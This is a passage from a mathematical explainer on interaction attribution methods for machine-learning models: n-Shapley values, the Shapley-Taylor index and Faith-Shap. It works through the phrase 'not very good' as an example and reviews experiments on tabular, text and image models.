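Adding a term for all three words upsets the total again, because their SII of 3 would bring it from −1 to 2. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, solve this for groups of any size with what they call n-Shapley values. Their $n$ is the explanation order, which we write as $k$. Starting from the Shapley values at order 1, they define

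$$\Phi^k(S) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{SII}(S) & \text{if } s = k, \\[4pt] \Phi^{k-1}(S) + B_{k-s} \displaystyle\sum_{T \supset S,\; t = k} \mathrm{SII}(T) & \text{if } s < k. \end{cases}$$

At order 2 these are the SHAP interaction values, with the two halves of each pair added together. The coefficients are again the Bernoulli numbers, which start with $B_0 = 1$ and satisfy

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{m}{j} B_j = 0 \qquad \text{for every } m \geq 2.$$

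This property is exactly what keeps the total fixed. When the order rises from $k-1$ to $k$, each coalition of size $k$ adds its SII once as a new term. It also changes the terms of its smaller subsets, and it has $\binom{k}{s}$ subsets of size $s$. Altogether its SII enters the total

$$1 + \sum_{s=1}^{k-1} \binom{k}{s} B_{k-s} = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{k}{j} B_j = 0$$

times. In the example, the three-word term adds 3, takes 1.5 from each of the three pairs and gives 0.5 back to each of the three words, and $3 - 4.5 + 1.5 = 0$.

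| Coalition | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −6 | −2.5 | −2 |
| very | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 5.5 | 6 |
| not, very | | 1.5 | 0 |
| not, good | | −8.5 | −10 |
| very, good | | 3.5 | 2 |
| not, very, good | | | 3 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

### The full correction returns the dividends

The last column contains the Harsanyi dividends. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

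$$\Phi^k(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S,\; t \leq k} B_{t-s}\, \mathrm{SII}(T),$$

and at $k = n$ this is the formula of Grabisch and colleagues that gave the dividend of −2 for "not" earlier. To see why it works in every game, recall that the SII of $T$ includes $a(L)/(l-t+1)$ from each coalition $L$ that contains $T$. Let $m = l - s$ be the number of features in $L$ outside $S$. The formula then counts $a(L)$

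$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{m}{j} \frac{B_j}{m-j+1} = \frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{m+1}{j} B_j$$

times. By the same property of the Bernoulli numbers, this is 0 unless $m = 0$, when it is 1. Only $a(S)$ remains.

The complete set of SII terms therefore loses no information about $v$. Grabisch, in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, accordingly lists the SII next to the dividends among the invertible linear transforms of a game. One can even recover the expected joint effects at any point of the cube's diagonal, where each feature is present with probability $\lambda$. Fujimoto and colleagues do this by replacing the Bernoulli numbers with the Bernoulli polynomials, the first of which are $1$, $\lambda - \tfrac12$ and $\lambda^2 - \lambda + \tfrac16$. For "good", whose two pairs have SII terms that sum to −5,

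$$3 - 5\left(\lambda - \tfrac12\right) + 3\left(\lambda^2 - \lambda + \tfrac16\right) = 6 - 8\lambda + 3\lambda^2,$$

which is the derivative that we found earlier from the dividends. What fails in the SII is only the reading of its terms as parts of a sum.

Recovery needs every term, though. An order-2 explanation of 20 features has 210 numbers, while the game has 1,048,575 scores that can vary independently.

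### Orders in between

When the explanation stops at order $k$, the sum in the proof stops early for coalitions with more than $k$ members. Their dividends then leave a remainder in the smaller terms:

$$\Phi^k(S) = a(S) + \sum_{T \supset S,\; t > k} c_T\, a(T), \qquad c_T = \sum_{j=0}^{k-s} \binom{t-s}{j} \frac{B_j}{t-s-j+1}.$$

A pure interaction of four features with an output of 1 shows what the remainder can look like:

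| Order | Each feature | Each pair | Each group of three | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | | | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Bordt and von Luxburg print the binomial coefficient in $c_T$ as $\binom{k-s}{j}$. This appears to be a slip, since it would give each feature 1/12 at order 2 and a total of 7/3.)

At order 2 every feature has a negative main effect, although no feature lowers the output in any context. The six pairs sum to 2, so the four main effects must sum to −1. This gets worse with larger interactions. For example, in a pure interaction of ten features, the pairs sum to 5 and the main effects to −4. In the phrase, "very" has a main effect of −0.5 at order 2, although adding it never lowers the score.

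Lundberg and colleagues call an attribution method consistent if a change to the model that increases a feature's impact never decreases its attribution. They write that SHAP interaction values extend this guarantee to interaction effects, but it doesn't hold for the main effects. For example, adding the four-way interaction to a model lowers each main effect by ¼, even though it never reduces what any feature contributes.

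The sign of a term at order 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the higher orders. The main effect of "not" stays negative, moving from −6 to −2.5 to −2, but that of "very" goes from 2 to −0.5 to 0. Someone who reported only the order-2 terms might conclude that "very" makes the phrase slightly more negative.

The order-2 terms still describe the phrase better than Shapley values alone. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) derives what they sum to on a subset $T$ of the features:

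$$\sum_{i \in T} \phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in T,\; j \notin T} \mathrm{SII}(ij).$$

The SII of a pair inside $T$ cancels out of the sum, because each member's term subtracts half of it and the pair's own term adds it back. For "very good" the sum is $5 - \tfrac12(1.5 - 8.5) = 8.5$, and the score is 8. The order-2 sums are off by 0.5 for every single word and pair, whereas the sums of Shapley values are off by 2 to 4. The sums are exact for every subset only at full order.

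### The axiom given up

The adjusted index still satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, because each adjusted term is a fixed linear combination of SII terms and every group that contains a dummy has an SII of 0. But from order 2 onwards it loses efficiency for values, since the single-feature terms are no longer Shapley values and no longer sum to the output by themselves. The two-feature unanimity game showed that the adjustment could not keep every property.

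Bordt and von Luxburg show that, at any order, dividing each group's term equally among its members and adding each share to that member's main effect recovers the Shapley values. They use this to draw one stacked bar per feature, with a colour for each group size. The bars show how much interaction there is at each size but generally not which features interact.

The recursive axiom holds only if the order drops by one at each step. The order-2 term for "not" and "good" is −8.5, which is the Shapley value of "good" with "not" always present minus its Shapley value with "not" absent. Both Shapley values are order-1 terms. Using the order-2 main effects of "good" in the same two situations would instead give −4 − 6 = −10.

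The consistency condition for partnerships fails too. When the tokenizer in the earlier example splits "good" into two pieces, the pair gets 3 at order 2, while the unsplit word had a main effect of 5.5.

### When the repair is exact

The remainder disappears if no coalition with more than $k$ members has a dividend. Bordt and von Luxburg connect this case to generalized additive models, a class of models that statisticians consider easy to interpret because one can plot their parts separately. A model of this kind has order $k$ if it is a sum of functions of at most $k$ features each:

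$$f(x) = \sum_{|S| \leq k} f_S(x_S).$$

If a model is a sum of component functions that each depend on at most $k$ inputs, n-Shapley values of order $k$ provably recover it exactly. Every term $\Phi^k(S)$ equals one component function, evaluated at the input. For $k = 1$, ordinary Shapley values are therefore a complete explanation of a model without interactions, even if its component functions are nonlinear. The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap give the same terms in this case.

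The result holds for masks that use marginal sampling or a fixed baseline, and for conditional sampling if the features are independent. For each component $f_T$, any coalition $S$ with more than $k$ members contains at least one feature $i$ that is not in $T$, so $f_T$ ignores it. If the presence of $i$ leaves the average of $f_T$ unchanged, the scores with and without $i$ cancel in the dividend of $S$. Each mask has its own functional decomposition, so the recovered components depend on the chosen mask and can differ from the functions in the model's code.

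Under conditional sampling with dependent features, knowing $i$ can change what one expects of $f_T$, and the cancellation fails. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with correlated normal features, the earlier example of a spurious interaction, Bordt and von Luxburg find that the Shapley value of $x_1$ is

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right) x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\, x_2.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $x_1 = 1$, the first feature gets 1 if $x_2 = 1$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = -1$, although the model only adds the two features. Marginal sampling gives it $x_1 = 1$ in both cases.

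The terms stop changing once the order $k$ reaches the size of the largest interaction, but they can also stay the same from one order to the next before that. An analyst therefore can't find the model's highest order of interaction by raising $k$ until the terms stop changing. In the majority vote of three features, for example, every pair has an SII of 0, so the terms are the same at orders 1 and 2 and change only at order 3.

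### Experiments on tabular data

Bordt and von Luxburg tested the recovery result on census data. They used a generalized additive model that predicts from 10 features whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. The Shapley values of one feature, estimated with standard software, lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature.

They then measured how much interaction four kinds of classifier contain, none of them a neural network: a generalized additive model without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies by a vote among the most similar training examples. Their measure is the average coalition size, weighted by the absolute dividends. For "not very good" it would be 41/23, or about 1.8. On four data sets, the model without interactions was fairly competitive, though on the more complex data some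 model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model, so a high degree doesn't show that a model needs its interactions. It also doesn't show that people would find the model hard to understand, since one can explain a nearest-neighbour classifier by listing the neighbours.

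The tests also show how many samples the terms need. For a checkerboard function, whose only effect is a single interaction among $m$ of 10 features, the team estimated each $v(S)$ using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way interaction they could only detect reliably, and small samples produced spurious effects among fewer features.

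The same happened with the nearest-neighbour classifier for commuting times. These are three of its estimated dividends, with the features numbered from 0:

| Features | 500 samples | 5,000 samples | 133,549 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2357 | 0.2478 | 0.2505 |
| 2, 7 | 0.0752 | 0.0695 | 0.0677 |
| 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.0045 | −0.0030 | −0.0049 |

The main effect is nearly right with 500 samples, but the four-way term has the wrong sign.

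Fumagalli and colleagues applied the values to a version of the language model DistilBERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In an order-3 explanation of one review, the pairs "is, not" and "not, bad" and the group "'ll, love, this" had strongly positive scores. The score for "not, bad" fits the idea that "not" reverses "bad". At order 3, a pair's score is its SII minus half the sum of the SIIs of all groups of three that contain it, so the score would change if the explanation stopped at pairs.

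## The Shapley-Taylor index

The terms of the adjusted SII add up to the right total, but at intermediate orders they can have puzzling signs, such as −0.5 for "very". Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index keeps linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry, but replaces the recursive axiom with interaction efficiency, which requires the terms up to a chosen explanation order $k$ to add up to that total.

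For single features, these four conditions determine the Shapley value. From order 2 onwards, as Tsai and colleagues point out, more than one index satisfies them. The adjusted SII is one example. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition.

### The interaction distribution axiom

The new axiom concerns the unanimity game on a set $T$, which is a pure interaction among the members of $T$. It requires that

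$$I(S) = 0 \quad \text{for every } S \subsetneq T \text{ with } |S| < k.$$

At order 2, for example, a pure interaction among three words adds nothing to the single-word terms. The axiom doesn't apply to subsets with exactly $k$ members because an interaction among more than $k$ features has no term of its own, so its value must go to those subsets.

Dhamdhere and colleagues want each term of size below $k$ to capture only interactions of its own size. They accept that the terms of size $k$ mix interactions of that size with larger ones, and call this "reductive". Raising $k$ reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

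Unanimity games again show that the axioms allow only one index. In the game on $T$, any coalition with a member outside $T$ contains a dummy and gets 0. The new axiom gives 0 to every proper subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ members. If $T$ itself has fewer than $k$ members, only $T$ is left, and interaction efficiency gives it the full 1. If $T$ has $t \geq k$ members, its $\binom{t}{k}$ subsets of size $k$ are left. By symmetry they get equal amounts, and by interaction efficiency those amounts sum to 1, so each gets $1/\binom{t}{k}$. Linearity extends the result to every game:

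$$\mathrm{STI}_k(S) = \begin{cases} a(S) & \text{if } s < k, \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{\binom{t}{k}} & \text{if } s = k. \end{cases}$$

Below order $k$ each coalition gets its own dividend. At order $k$ it also gets an equal share of every larger dividend whose coalition contains it. In the phrase "not very good", the only dividend that order 2 has to share out is the 3 of the whole phrase, and each pair gets 1 of it:

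| Coalition | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| very | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| not, very | | 1 | 0 |
| not, good | | −9 | −10 |
| very, good | | 3 | 2 |
| not, very, good | | | 3 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The index equals the Shapley value at order 1 and the Harsanyi dividends at order $n$. A coalition's term stays fixed once the order $k$ exceeds the coalition's size, whereas the single-word terms of the adjusted SII keep changing up to the last order.

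The Shapley-Taylor index does not satisfy the recursive axiom. For "not" and "good", the axiom would give −8.5 starting from Shapley values, or −10 starting from order-2 terms, as with the adjusted SII, but the index gives −9.

### The definition by random orderings

Dhamdhere and colleagues define the index by adding the features in random order, as for the Shapley value. For a coalition with fewer than $k$ members, the index is its discrete derivative at the empty set, regardless of the order. For a coalition with $k$ members, the index is the average, over all orders, of its discrete derivative at the set of features that come before any of its members.

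With three words and $k = 2$, only the first word to arrive matters, because it can be the context for the other two:

| First to arrive | not, very | not, good | very, good | Single words | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | −10 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| very | 0 | −7 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| good | 3 | −10 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | −9 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Each row has the right total because, in any one order, the whole dividend of a coalition of $k$ or more features goes to the group of its last $k$ members to arrive. Only for that group does the context contain all the coalition's other members. Over all orders, each group of $k$ members comes last equally often, so the groups receive equal shares.

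The orderings also lead to a closed form. The context of $S$ is exactly $T$ if the first $t$ arrivals are the members of $T$ and the next arrival belongs to $S$. The first event has probability $1/\binom{n}{t}$. Given that, the second has probability $k/(n-t)$. Their product simplifies, and for $s = k$

$$\mathrm{STI}_k(S) = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{t}}\, \Delta_S v(T).$$

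These weights favour small contexts, because the context contains only the features that arrive before the first member of $S$. With 20 features, the average context of a pair contains 6 of the other 18, compared with 9 for the SII and 12 for the chaining index, which counts all features outside $S$ that arrive before the last member of $S$.

### The Taylor series and its remainder

A Taylor series reconstructs a function from its derivatives at one point. If the series stops early, a remainder makes up the difference. The Shapley-Taylor index applies this to $h(\lambda)$, the value of the multilinear extension on the main diagonal of the cube, where each feature is present with probability $\lambda$. Expanding around $\lambda = 0$, where everything is masked, gives

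$$h(1) = h(0) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{h^{(j)}(0)}{j!} + \int_0^1 \frac{(1-\lambda)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\, h^{(k)}(\lambda)\, d\lambda.$$

The left side is $v(N)$ and $h(0)$ is $v(\varnothing)$. Because $h(\lambda)$ is the sum of $a(S)\lambda^s$ over all coalitions, the $j$-th term of the series is the sum of all dividends of size $j$. These are the Shapley-Taylor terms below order $k$. The remainder is the sum of the terms of size $k$, each of which equals

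$$\mathrm{STI}_k(S) = \int_0^1 k(1-\lambda)^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial^k g}{\prod_{i \in S} \partial x_i}(\lambda, \dots, \lambda)\, d\lambda.$$

For the phrase, $h(\lambda) = 4\lambda - 8\lambda^2 + 3\lambda^3$. At order 2 the first derivative at 0 contributes 4, the total of the single words. The remainder is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\lambda)(-16 + 18\lambda)\, d\lambda = -8 + 3 = -5,$$

the total of the pairs.

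The factor $k(1-\lambda)^{k-1}$ comes from the random orderings. If each feature arrives at an independent time chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, this factor is the probability density of the time at which the first member of $S$ arrives. At time $\lambda$, each feature outside $S$ has already arrived with probability $\lambda$.

As in any Taylor series, the low-order terms depend only on the function near the point of expansion, which here is the fully masked input, and the remainder accounts for everything else.

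### Why non-negative weights leave no other choice

The interaction distribution axiom follows from interaction efficiency for any index that averages joint effects with non-negative weights. When every coalition has a term, the Harsanyi dividends are the only cardinal-probabilistic index that satisfies interaction efficiency. The argument extends to explanations that only include interactions up to order $k$.

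As before, let $q_t^s \geq 0$ be the share of $a(T)$ that goes to a subset $S$ of size $s$. It equals the total weight on those contexts of $S$ that contain the rest of $T$, so $q_s^s = 1$. In the unanimity game on $T$, interaction efficiency at order $k$ requires

$$\sum_{s=1}^{\min(t,k)} \binom{t}{s}\, q_t^s = 1.$$

Suppose first that $T$ has at most $k$ members. The sum then includes the term for $T$ itself, which is already 1. The other terms cannot be negative, so they are all 0.

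Take a coalition $S$ with fewer than $k$ members and add one outside feature $j$. The enlarged coalition has at most $k$ members, so $q_{s+1}^s = 0$. This means the contexts of $S$ that contain $j$ have a total weight of 0, and since no weight is negative, each has a weight of 0. The same holds for every outside feature, so all the weight of $S$ lies on the empty context and $I(S) = a(S)$.

For a coalition $T$ with more than $k$ members, coalitions smaller than $k$ receive none of $T$'s dividend, so the requirement reduces to $\binom{t}{k}\, q_t^k = 1$. Each term of size $k$ therefore receives an equal share, $1/\binom{t}{k}$, which gives the Shapley-Taylor index.

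Any other index with the right total must give up linearity, symmetry or the dummy axiom, or use negative weights. The adjusted SII uses negative weights. With three features, its order-2 main effect is ⅚ of what a feature adds alone, plus ⅙ of what it adds to each of the other features separately, minus ⅙ of what it adds to both together. For "very" this is

$$\tfrac56 \times 0 + \tfrac16 \times 0 + \tfrac16 \times 2 - \tfrac16 \times 5 = -\tfrac12.$$

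"Very" gets a negative term because its largest contribution, the 5 points that it adds to "not good", has a negative weight.

Gevaert and Saeys consider what happens without symmetry. If some orderings are more likely than others, averaging over them still gives the right total, because each ordering gives that total on its own. They leave open whether every index with non-negative weights that satisfies both interaction efficiency and the distribution axiom is such an average. The argument above for coalitions smaller than $k$ does not assume that weights depend only on set sizes, so the distribution axiom is redundant here too. Only the terms of size $k$ remain in question. For $k = 1$, the answer is yes, by a theorem of the game theorist Robert Weber.

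### Sentiment, house prices and reading comprehension

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, but they also applied the index at order 2 to three models. The first is a convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where each absent word is given a zero embedding. They looked for large pair terms in 100 test sentences. The closed form needs the score of every subset of words, and a whole sentence has too many subsets to score. They therefore used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output along a path from the baseline to the input, to select a few influential words and applied the formula only to those.

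Dhamdhere and colleagues report each pair's interaction as a fraction of the total change in the network's output. In "won't be disappointed", the negation has an interaction of 0.778. "Both" intensifies "inspiring" by 0.1. "Crisp" has an interaction of 0.48 with the "A" that opens the review, although "A" has almost no effect alone. They infer that the network gives "crisp" more weight at the start of a review. In a sentence that praises several singers, a pair has an interaction of −0.224, the opposite sign to its individual effects. "Terrific" has an interaction of −0.545 in a sentence about a named actor and director. They conclude that the network discounts praise in the third person, which they consider natural because reviews are written in the first person.

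The negation result is what we would hope for from a working sentiment model. The other interpretations are less certain because they explain single sentences chosen for their interest. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not report testing them on new sentences, such as a review with "crisp" moved away from the start. The preselection can also miss interactions, since a word may not look influential if its positive and negative effects cancel.

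The second model is a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicts house prices in Boston from 13 features. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained it on 385 of the 506 data points and replaced absent features with their training means. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When the predicted price was below average, for example, the individual effects were negative and the pair terms positive, so two unfavorable features together lowered the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects. They think this is because the features are correlated. Since the baseline uses fixed means, correlation can only affect the pair terms through what the forest learned from it, for instance if different trees rely on different features that carry the same information.

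The third model, QANet, answers questions by marking a span in a paragraph. Earlier work had examined whether such models ignore important words in the question. Pair terms can also show which words in the paragraph a question word is matched with. Pairs are the natural unit of explanation for this task because the answer depends on relating two texts. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacts with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, the phrase "total touchdowns" matches its counterpart.

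More recent work uses the index for a similar purpose during training. *Beyond Global Alignment* (2026) matches written descriptions with recordings of human movement. It pools the text and motion tokens, puts them in random order, and measures the joint effect of one text token and one motion token in the context of the tokens that precede both. The values are highest for pairs that belong together. A small model learns to predict these values so that training does not have to go through all the orderings.

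### Joint effects by context size

A pair term averages over contexts of very different sizes, and splitting it by size shows where a network's interactions arise. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, do this with the multi-order interaction $I^{(m)}(ij)$, the average joint effect of $i$ and $j$ over all contexts of exactly $m$ features. They call $m$ the order of the interaction, which is not the explanation order $k$. The output then splits into

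$$v(N) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i} a(i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{m=0}^{n-2} \frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\, I^{(m)}(ij).$$

This is the Shapley-Taylor index at order 2, grouped by context size. There are $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts of size $m$, and by the closed form their total weight is

$$\frac{2}{n} \cdot \frac{\binom{n-2}{m}}{\binom{n-1}{m}} = \frac{2(n-1-m)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The double sum counts each pair twice, as $ij$ and as $ji$, which accounts for the factor of 2. For "not" and "good", the joint effect is −10 at $m = 0$ and −7 at $m = 1$, with weights of ⅔ and ⅓.

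Deng, Ren and colleagues measured the average absolute value of $I^{(m)}$ in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet image classifiers and in smaller networks for tabular data. For the images, they used patches as features, the log-odds of the correct class as output and the average pixel value as the baseline. For each data set, they sampled 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of neighbouring patches per image, and 100 contexts of each size for each pair.

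The joint effects were usually strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the features were present, and weak when about half were. The pattern appeared across designs and data sets, and persisted throughout training in one network they followed. They call it a representation bottleneck, meaning that networks learn very simple and very complex interactions but rarely those in between. They also argue that people do the opposite and learn most from a half-visible picture, but they support this with an illustration of a horse, not an experiment.

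Deng, Ren and colleagues explain this by arguing that training signals cancel. With 20 features, a pair has one context with no other features but 48,620 contexts with nine. If the gradients of the joint effects in different contexts are independent and average zero, the gradient of their mean shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of contexts. The predicted curves match the measured ones well, but only after the researchers replace the number of input features with a smaller number, on the grounds that the network's internal representation has fewer dimensions.

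The measurement takes the absolute value after averaging over contexts, so strong joint effects that differ in sign between contexts cancel and count as weak. The result therefore concerns average joint effects, and a network could still respond strongly to a pair in particular half-masked images.

The bottleneck does not reflect a limit on what networks can learn, either. The team added terms to the training objective that strengthened or suppressed interactions at chosen context sizes. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy was 88.5 per cent with normal training and 86.7 per cent when they strengthened interactions at middle context sizes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 56.0 and 53.9 per cent.

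Context size mattered more for robustness. Under an adversarial attack on a five-layer network for census data, accuracy was 38 per cent with normal training, 42 per cent when training favoured small contexts and 7 per cent when it favoured large ones. The Shapley-Taylor index gives these large-context effects little weight. With many features, contexts that contain more than 90 per cent of the other features receive about 1 per cent of a pair's weight, compared with 19 per cent for those that contain less than 10 per cent. An analyst who looks only at the pair terms could therefore overlook the interactions that an attack exploits.

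### The cost of ignoring larger contexts

Terms below order $k$ give zero weight to larger contexts. Tsai and colleagues object that this weakens the lower-order terms and favours the highest-order terms too heavily. In the phrase, "good" gets 6 at order 2 because it adds 6 when both other words are masked, although it adds −4 once "not" is present. With 20 features, each single-feature term depends on one input with 19 features masked and another with all 20 masked. Such inputs may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

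The terms of order $k$ have a problem too, because they absorb every larger interaction. The pair "not" and "very" gets 1 at order 2 although the two words have no joint effect by themselves. In a vote among seven features where no feature can win alone, the single-feature terms are 0, and by symmetry and interaction efficiency each of the 21 pairs gets 1/21. These values are the same whether the vote needs a majority of four or all seven.

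The index also depends on how the analyst divides the input. Suppose a tokenizer splits "good" into two pieces that affect the output only together. At order 2, each piece gets 0 and the pair of pieces gets about 3.8, whereas the unsplit word had 6. The pair "not" and "good" had −9, but after the split, "not" gets about −2.8 with each piece.

Dhamdhere and colleagues would regard part of this as intended, since a single-word term that took account of larger contexts would also include interactions, which they want to keep separate. The −10 between "not" and "good" should appear in the pair's term, not the term for "good". This defence works for interactions of up to $k$ features, but the terms of size $k$ mix larger interactions together, so the defence fails for them.

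By the uniqueness argument, if the weights are non-negative and the terms have the right total, the lower-order terms cannot reflect larger contexts. Tsai and colleagues want them to do so while keeping interaction efficiency, so their index has to use negative weights.

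## Faith-Shap: interaction terms from a constrained regression

Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, predicts the score of each subset of features by adding up the terms inside that subset. Its terms are chosen to minimize the overall error of these predictions. Shapley values already minimize this error among explanations that give one number to each feature.

### The Shapley value as a best fit

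Give each feature a number $x_i$ and use the sum of these numbers over $S$ to predict $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$. With $n$ numbers and $2^n$ scores, most predictions will be wrong. We can still require the prediction for the full input to be exact and minimise the weighted squared errors on the other subsets:

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \subsetneq N} \mu(s)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

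With these weights the solution is the Shapley value, a result that Tsai and colleagues credit to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau (1988). To see why, move a small amount from $x_j$ to $x_i$. The total stays the same, and only predictions for subsets with exactly one of the two features change. At the minimum such a move cannot help, which gives

$$(x_i - x_j)\sum_{T} \mu(t+1) = \sum_{T} \mu(t+1)\,\bigl[v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j)\bigr],$$

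where $T$ runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. The difference between the two numbers is therefore a weighted average of how much more $i$ adds than $j$. Subtracting the formula for $\phi_j$ from the one for $\phi_i$ gives an average of the same kind, with weights $t!\,(n-t-2)!/(n-1)!$. These are proportional to $\mu(t+1)$, so all the differences agree, and so does the total. "Good" scores 8 more than "not" when each stands alone and 10 more when each stands with "very". The average is 9, the difference between their Shapley values of 3 and −6.

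The regression gives more weight to small and large subsets than to medium-sized ones. With 20 features, the total weight of the subsets of size 1 is about five times that of the subsets of size 10. With three words, the six subsets other than the empty and full phrases have equal weight, and the squared errors of the Shapley values sum to 51.

### Terms for groups

Tsai and colleagues replace the additive prediction with a polynomial of degree $k$ in the variables that record which features are present. Its coefficients are the interaction terms, and they minimise

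$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \leq k} I(T)\Bigr)^2.$$

An infinite weight on a subset means the polynomial must match that subset's score exactly. Tsai and colleagues allow infinite weights only on the empty and full sets, because a low-degree polynomial may be unable to match more scores at once. All other weights must be positive and finite.

The axioms then narrow down the weights. Linearity holds for any weights, and symmetry holds exactly when the weights depend only on the size of the subset. Interaction efficiency holds exactly when the empty and full sets both have infinite weight. With a finite weight, however large, the regression may leave a small error on the full input if that reduces errors elsewhere. The dummy axiom forces the remaining weights to be the $\mu(s)$ that produce the Shapley value. Faith-Shap is therefore the only index from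 such a regression that satisfies all four axioms.

The theorem does not rule out the adjusted SII or the Shapley-Taylor index, which satisfy the same four axioms but do not come from this kind of regression. Tsai and colleagues add a condition, faithfulness to the scores of all subsets, which they consider more natural than the recursive or the distribution axiom. But the fit is best only under the weights $\mu(s)$, which follow from the axioms regardless of which masked inputs an analyst cares about.

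At order $n$ the polynomial has as many coefficients as there are scores. The fit is then exact whatever the weights, and the terms are the Harsanyi dividends. At lower orders, Faith-Shap has the closed form

$$I(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s}{k+s}\binom{k}{s} \sum_{T \supset S,\; t > k} \frac{\binom{t-1}{k}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}\, a(T).$$

A coalition's interaction term is its own dividend plus a fixed share, which can be negative, of the dividend of each larger coalition that contains it and has no term of its own.

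We can find the shares for "not very good" at order 2 without the formula. Only the three-word dividend of 3 lacks a term. Suppose each word receives $x$ of it and each pair receives $y$. The total is right if $3x + 3y = 3$. The prediction for a single word is then off by $x$, and the prediction for a pair is off by $2x + y = 1 + x$. The sum of squared errors,

$$3x^2 + 3(1+x)^2,$$

is smallest at $x = -\tfrac12$, so $y = \tfrac32$. "Not", "very" and "good" get −2.5, −0.5 and 5.5. The pairs get 1.5 ("not", "very"), −8.5 ("not", "good") and 3.5 ("very", "good"), and everything sums to −1.

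Each of the six intermediate predictions is off by 0.5, so the squared errors sum to 1.5. The Shapley-Taylor index has $x = 0$, so it predicts single words exactly but is off by 1 for every pair, and its squared errors sum to 3.

### Negative shares

The terms above equal those of the adjusted SII, but this is guaranteed only for games of up to three features. Tsai and colleagues show that Faith-Shap's terms of size $k$ are averages of joint effects along the main diagonal of the cube. For pairs, the density on the diagonal is $6\lambda(1-\lambda)$, whereas the SII uses a uniform density. The joint effect of "not" and "good" changes linearly along the diagonal, so any density that is symmetric around ½ gives −8.5. With a fourth feature, the joint effect can change nonlinearly, so the two averages can differ.

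A pure interaction of four features with an output of 1 shows the difference at order 2:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Adjusted SII | −0.25 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

For a pure interaction of $t$ features, the closed form gives each pair $6/(t(t+1))$ and each single feature $-2(t-2)/(t(t+1))$. The pairs never sum to more than 3 and the single features never sum to less than −2, however many features interact. The adjusted SII has no such limits. For ten features, the pairs sum to about 2.5 and the single features to about −1.5 under Faith-Shap, compared with 5 and −4 under the adjusted SII.

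The argument that left the Shapley-Taylor index as the only choice does not apply to Faith-Shap, because it assumed non-negative weights on all contexts and so ruled out the negative shares. Faith-Shap's terms of size $k$ do have non-negative weights. With 20 features, contexts of 7 to 11 features receive 37 per cent of a pair's weight, compared with 26 per cent in the SII. But the terms below size $k$ need some negative weights, which let them respond to larger contexts without changing the total. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it is still unclear whether these lower-order terms have a simple formula in discrete derivatives.

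Faith-Shap shares a drawback with the adjusted SII, because a feature that never lowers the output can still have a negative term. A single-feature term is a coefficient in a fitted polynomial and makes sense only together with the pair terms.

### A team with diminishing returns

Tsai and colleagues use a game with 11 players to argue that the fit is worth this cost. A task needs at least two people. Each person contributes 1, but each pair loses $p$ on average because its members may fail to cooperate:

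$$v(S) = s - p\binom{s}{2} \text{ for } s \geq 2, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

They would expect terms of about 1 for each person and $-p$ for each pair. At order 2 the indices give:

| Index | Each player, $p = 0.1$ | Each pair, $p = 0.1$ | Each player, $p = 0.2$ | Each pair, $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
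| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

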